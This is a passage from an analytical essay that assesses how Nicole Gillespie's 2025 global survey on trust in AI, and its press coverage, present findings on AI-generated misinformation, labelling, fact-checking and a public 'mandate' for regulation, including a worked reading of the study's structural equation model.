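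Professional fact-checks have a different weakness. Simon and Altay's review found that they reliably correct false beliefs but hardly change how people vote. Both methods also depend on somebody noticing a falsehood first, which gets harder as AI makes falsehoods easier to produce. Stronger fact-checking is reasonable to want because it would leave people better informed, but those who want it to protect election results may be expecting too much.

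### Labelling

People still see AI labels on news only occasionally. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, according to MediaPost, 77 per cent of respondents used news every day, but only 19 per cent saw AI labels on it daily and 28 per cent weekly. Part of the gap may be because some news was made without AI.

Labels may also lower trust in headlines that are true or written by people. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants judged news headlines, some true and some false, some written by people and some by AI, and the researchers varied which ones carried an "AI-generated" label. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a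 person or AI had written it.

The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Much of the distrust came from an assumption that AI had written the whole article without human supervision, so a label that explained what the AI had done might cause less distrust. The experiments used headlines, though, and a label on a realistic video of a politician may work differently, since viewers usually need to know that AI made the video.

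Missing labels are a harder problem, because a person trying to deceive others has good reason to strip out a watermark or use a system that doesn't add one. If honest publishers label their AI content and dishonest ones don't, people who have learned to look for labels may trust an unlabelled fake more than they did before. Labels would help people who can't tell what is real online only if nearly all AI content carried them.

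## How has Gillespie presented the findings, and do they bear her reading?

Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* lists four news items about the 2025 study, none of them about misinformation. Two are about how people use AI at work and whether they hide it from their bosses, one is about Australians' mistrust of AI, and one is about higher trust in emerging economies. Gillespie seems to have said very little about misinformation under her own name. The claims about eroding trust and a mandate for misinformation laws come from the study, which she led but wrote with four colleagues. Press offices repeated parts of it.

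### Her own words and the press office's

On the day the study came out, Gillespie and her co-author Steve Lockey published *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns* in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The article covers only the 32,352 respondents who had jobs. Forty-eight per cent said they had uploaded sensitive company or customer information to public AI tools, 66 per cent had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The article recommends training, workplace policies and a culture in which staff can admit to using AI. It doesn't mention deepfakes or elections. An employee who passes on a chatbot's error is, strictly speaking, spreading misinformation, but Gillespie and Lockey treat this as a problem for employers.

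Her other appearances have a similar emphasis. The Malaysian radio station BFM broadcast a half-hour interview with her, *Building Trust in the Age of AI at Work*, in September 2025. According to the station's description, the interview covers governance, overreliance on AI and ways for leaders to build confidence in it. Gillespie was also a featured speaker at a University of Melbourne symposium on assessment and generative AI. The university's profile of her lists seven research interests, including trust repair and the governance of AI, but not misinformation.

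The University of Melbourne's media release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, covers misinformation. It reports that 64 per cent of people are concerned about AI manipulating elections and that 87 per cent want "stronger laws" and better fact-checking. Both statements are unattributed press-office text. The word "stronger" is the press office's, as respondents had judged only whether there should be laws. Gillespie's quotations in the release are about trust, work, regulation and emerging economies. In one, she says the tension between AI's benefits and harms is "fuelling a public mandate for stronger regulation and governance of AI".

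The mandate in that quotation is for regulating AI in general, which 70 per cent of respondents thought necessary. Gillespie and colleagues also claim a "clear public mandate" on misinformation specifically in the study. The general claim was repeated more widely. Melbourne Business School reprinted the release almost word for word, and *Global Study*, a news item from Jersey Finance, which promotes the island's finance industry, also refers to a "public mandate" for AI regulation.

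### The argument for a mandate

Gillespie's quotation sums up an argument made throughout the study. About three in four people (four in five, according to the release) report benefits from AI, such as greater efficiency or easier access to information, and two in five report negative outcomes. While 42 per cent think the benefits outweigh the risks, 32 per cent think the opposite, and 26 per cent think they are about equal. Gillespie and colleagues argue that the harms are no longer "potential" risks but "realized impacts", and that people therefore want governments to act. They also argue that adequate safeguards would make people more willing to trust and accept AI, and that society could then get more of the benefits.

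KPMG helped pay for the study. In the release, its global head of AI, David Rowlands, links the findings to the "Trusted AI approach" the firm offers its clients.

The "two in five" figure is a share of only the respondents who had experience of the AI use they were assigned. It comes to about one in six of everyone surveyed, which is still a lot of people.

It is harder to show that these harms are "fuelling" the demand for regulation. Between 2022 and 2024, average worry about AI rose in 16 of the 17 countries that the team surveyed both times, but support for regulation stayed at 71 per cent. Seventy-nine per cent of people aged 55 and over think regulation is needed, compared with 61 per cent of the youngest group, although Gillespie and colleagues found that both concern about negative outcomes and experience of them were consistent across age groups. Harm may help to explain why support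 is high everywhere, but it doesn't explain why older people are more likely to support regulation or why support didn't grow.

In the release, Gillespie also mentions "a growing need for reassurance", which the data support better. In the same 17 countries, 80 per cent of people would be more willing to trust AI if organisations had measures such as monitoring and human oversight in place, up from 72 per cent.

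### Is AI-generated misinformation eroding trust?

Beside the chart of the six misinformation statements, Gillespie and colleagues write that their findings "suggest" people are losing trust in online content because of misinformation made with AI, "with ripple effects for trust in elections". They use "indicate" in the executive summary and "reinforce" in the conclusions, so people who read only the summary get a firmer claim than those who reach the chart. They are much more careful in the appendix, where they warn that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" because the data are self-reported and come from a single point in time.

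The findings cannot show that trust has eroded, because the team has put these statements to people only once and there is no earlier figure to compare with the 70 per cent who find online information hard to trust. The best evidence that AI is responsible is that respondents agreed with a statement, written by the researchers, that blamed it. The findings do support the narrower claim that most people say AI is one reason they have trouble trusting what they read online.

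The evidence for the claim about elections is weaker. Of the six statements, the relevant one measures concern about AI-generated content or bots manipulating elections. None measures trust in elections, and a person can be concerned about manipulation and still trust the result. If doubts about online content were spreading to elections, people who distrust online content should also be more likely to worry about elections. Gillespie and colleagues could check this with the answers they already have, but they don't report it. Australians and New Zealanders distrust online information more than average but worry less about elections, which doesn't fit the idea of a ripple effect very well, though two countries aren't enough to settle the question.

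Gillespie and colleagues add that the problem is worse because over half of people do not feel able to identify AI-generated misinformation. This slightly overstates the finding, since the 53 per cent who didn't agree that they could identify it include people who gave a neutral answer.

### The model of trust in AI

The idea that safeguards would raise trust rests on a structural equation model, a statistical model that estimates several relationships at once between things a single question can't measure well. Gillespie and colleagues used answers from 46,524 people to estimate how strongly four "drivers" predict trust in AI, and how strongly those drivers and trust predict acceptance of it. In the model, "trust" combines people's beliefs about whether AI is, for example, accurate and safe with their willingness to rely on it and share information with it.

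| Driver | Effect on trust in AI | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in safeguards and confidence in institutions | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The study reports standardised coefficients, which express both the driver and the outcome in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. This allows drivers measured on different scales to be compared. If two people match on the other three drivers but are one standard deviation apart in their belief in safeguards and institutions, the model predicts that the one with the stronger belief will trust AI more, by 0.62 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of trust were 1.5 points on a seven-point scale (an invented figure), that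 gap would be about 0.9 of a point. For the same difference in concern about risks, the more concerned person would trust AI less, by only about 0.1 of a point.

The last column of the table includes the indirect effect through trust. Trust predicts acceptance with a coefficient of 0.43, so the indirect effect of safeguards and institutions is 0.62 × 0.43, or about 0.27. Adding the direct effect of 0.17 gives a total of 0.44.

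These results do not concern trust in online content or elections. Someone can trust a chatbot to draft a letter and still doubt every video on Facebook. The model leaves out the six misinformation statements and includes misinformation only as one of the 13 risks that make up the last driver. The −0.08 is therefore not evidence that misinformation does little damage to trust in what people see online, nor is the 0.62 evidence that a misinformation law would repair that trust.

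Even as an account of trust in AI, the 0.62 is hard to interpret, because it combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with confidence that governments, technology companies, universities and others will use AI in the public interest. The model gives one coefficient for the pair, so the contribution of laws alone is unknown. Some of the questions also overlap with the outcome. Feeling comfortable with AI because there are enough safeguards, which counts towards the driver, is close to believing that AI is safe to use, which counts towards trust. This overlap probably partly explains why the four drivers together account for 79 per cent of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes.

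Trust in AI could also lead people to think the rules are adequate. Most of those who called the rules adequate knew of none, so many of them probably trusted AI already and assumed that somebody had it under control. If so, passing better laws might change their trust very little.

The changes since 2022 raise a similar doubt. In the 17 countries, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while the perceived adequacy of safeguards stayed at 4.0, so something else must have lowered trust. Lower confidence in institutions, the other part of the strongest driver, may have done so, but the team does not track that over time. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people have used AI more and noticed its limits, which seems likely.

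### Does "mandate" fit?

There is a good case for Gillespie's reading. Concern about AI's risks is similar in countries that differ greatly in wealth, politics and enthusiasm for the technology. A clear majority in every country, from 60 to 86 per cent, supports international regulation of AI. The answers on misinformation are also consistent with each other, since people who can't tell what is real have good reason to want help. An endnote in the study lists four independent surveys that also found public demand for AI regulation. A model much like the current one fitted the data from the earlier 17-country survey too, so the 0.62 is unlikely to be a fluke, though this doesn't settle how to interpret it.

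Gillespie and colleagues also handle their findings more carefully than a summary of their argument suggests. They leave out small differences between groups because even trivial ones can be statistically significant in so large a sample. They don't treat trust as good in itself, and they describe the lower trust in advanced economies as "appropriate rational caution" rather than a deficit. This matters for misinformation because a person who has become more doubtful about online videos may be judging them better than before.

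"Mandate" is still a strong word for survey results. In politics it usually means the authority voters give a government to carry out a programme they could have rejected. The survey did not present respondents with a programme, and its statement about misinformation laws mentioned no penalties or drawbacks. On AI in general, respondents approved of all five forms of regulation they were asked about, which gives a government little guidance on which to choose.

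The word is fair as a loose term for majority support. A politician who ignores AI-generated misinformation can't plausibly say that the public doesn't care about it. But a minister who cited the 87 per cent in support of a particular bill would be claiming approval that the respondents didn't give. "Broad support for action" would describe the findings accurately without losing anything important.

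The study's recommendations are more modest than its talk of a mandate. Gillespie and colleagues advise news and social media companies to invest in fact-checking and develop tools that help users identify AI-generated content. The researchers don't assess which methods work, but their endnote on Meta's cuts to fact-checking refers readers to an evidence guide by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

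Gillespie and colleagues make seven recommendations to governments, and only the last is about misinformation: "Invest in methods to combat mis- and disinformation." In another, they call for faster progress on enforceable AI regulation, which could include rules on misinformation, but they don't say what such rules should prohibit. They do not propose a law against AI-generated misinformation, although 88 per cent of their respondents wanted such laws.
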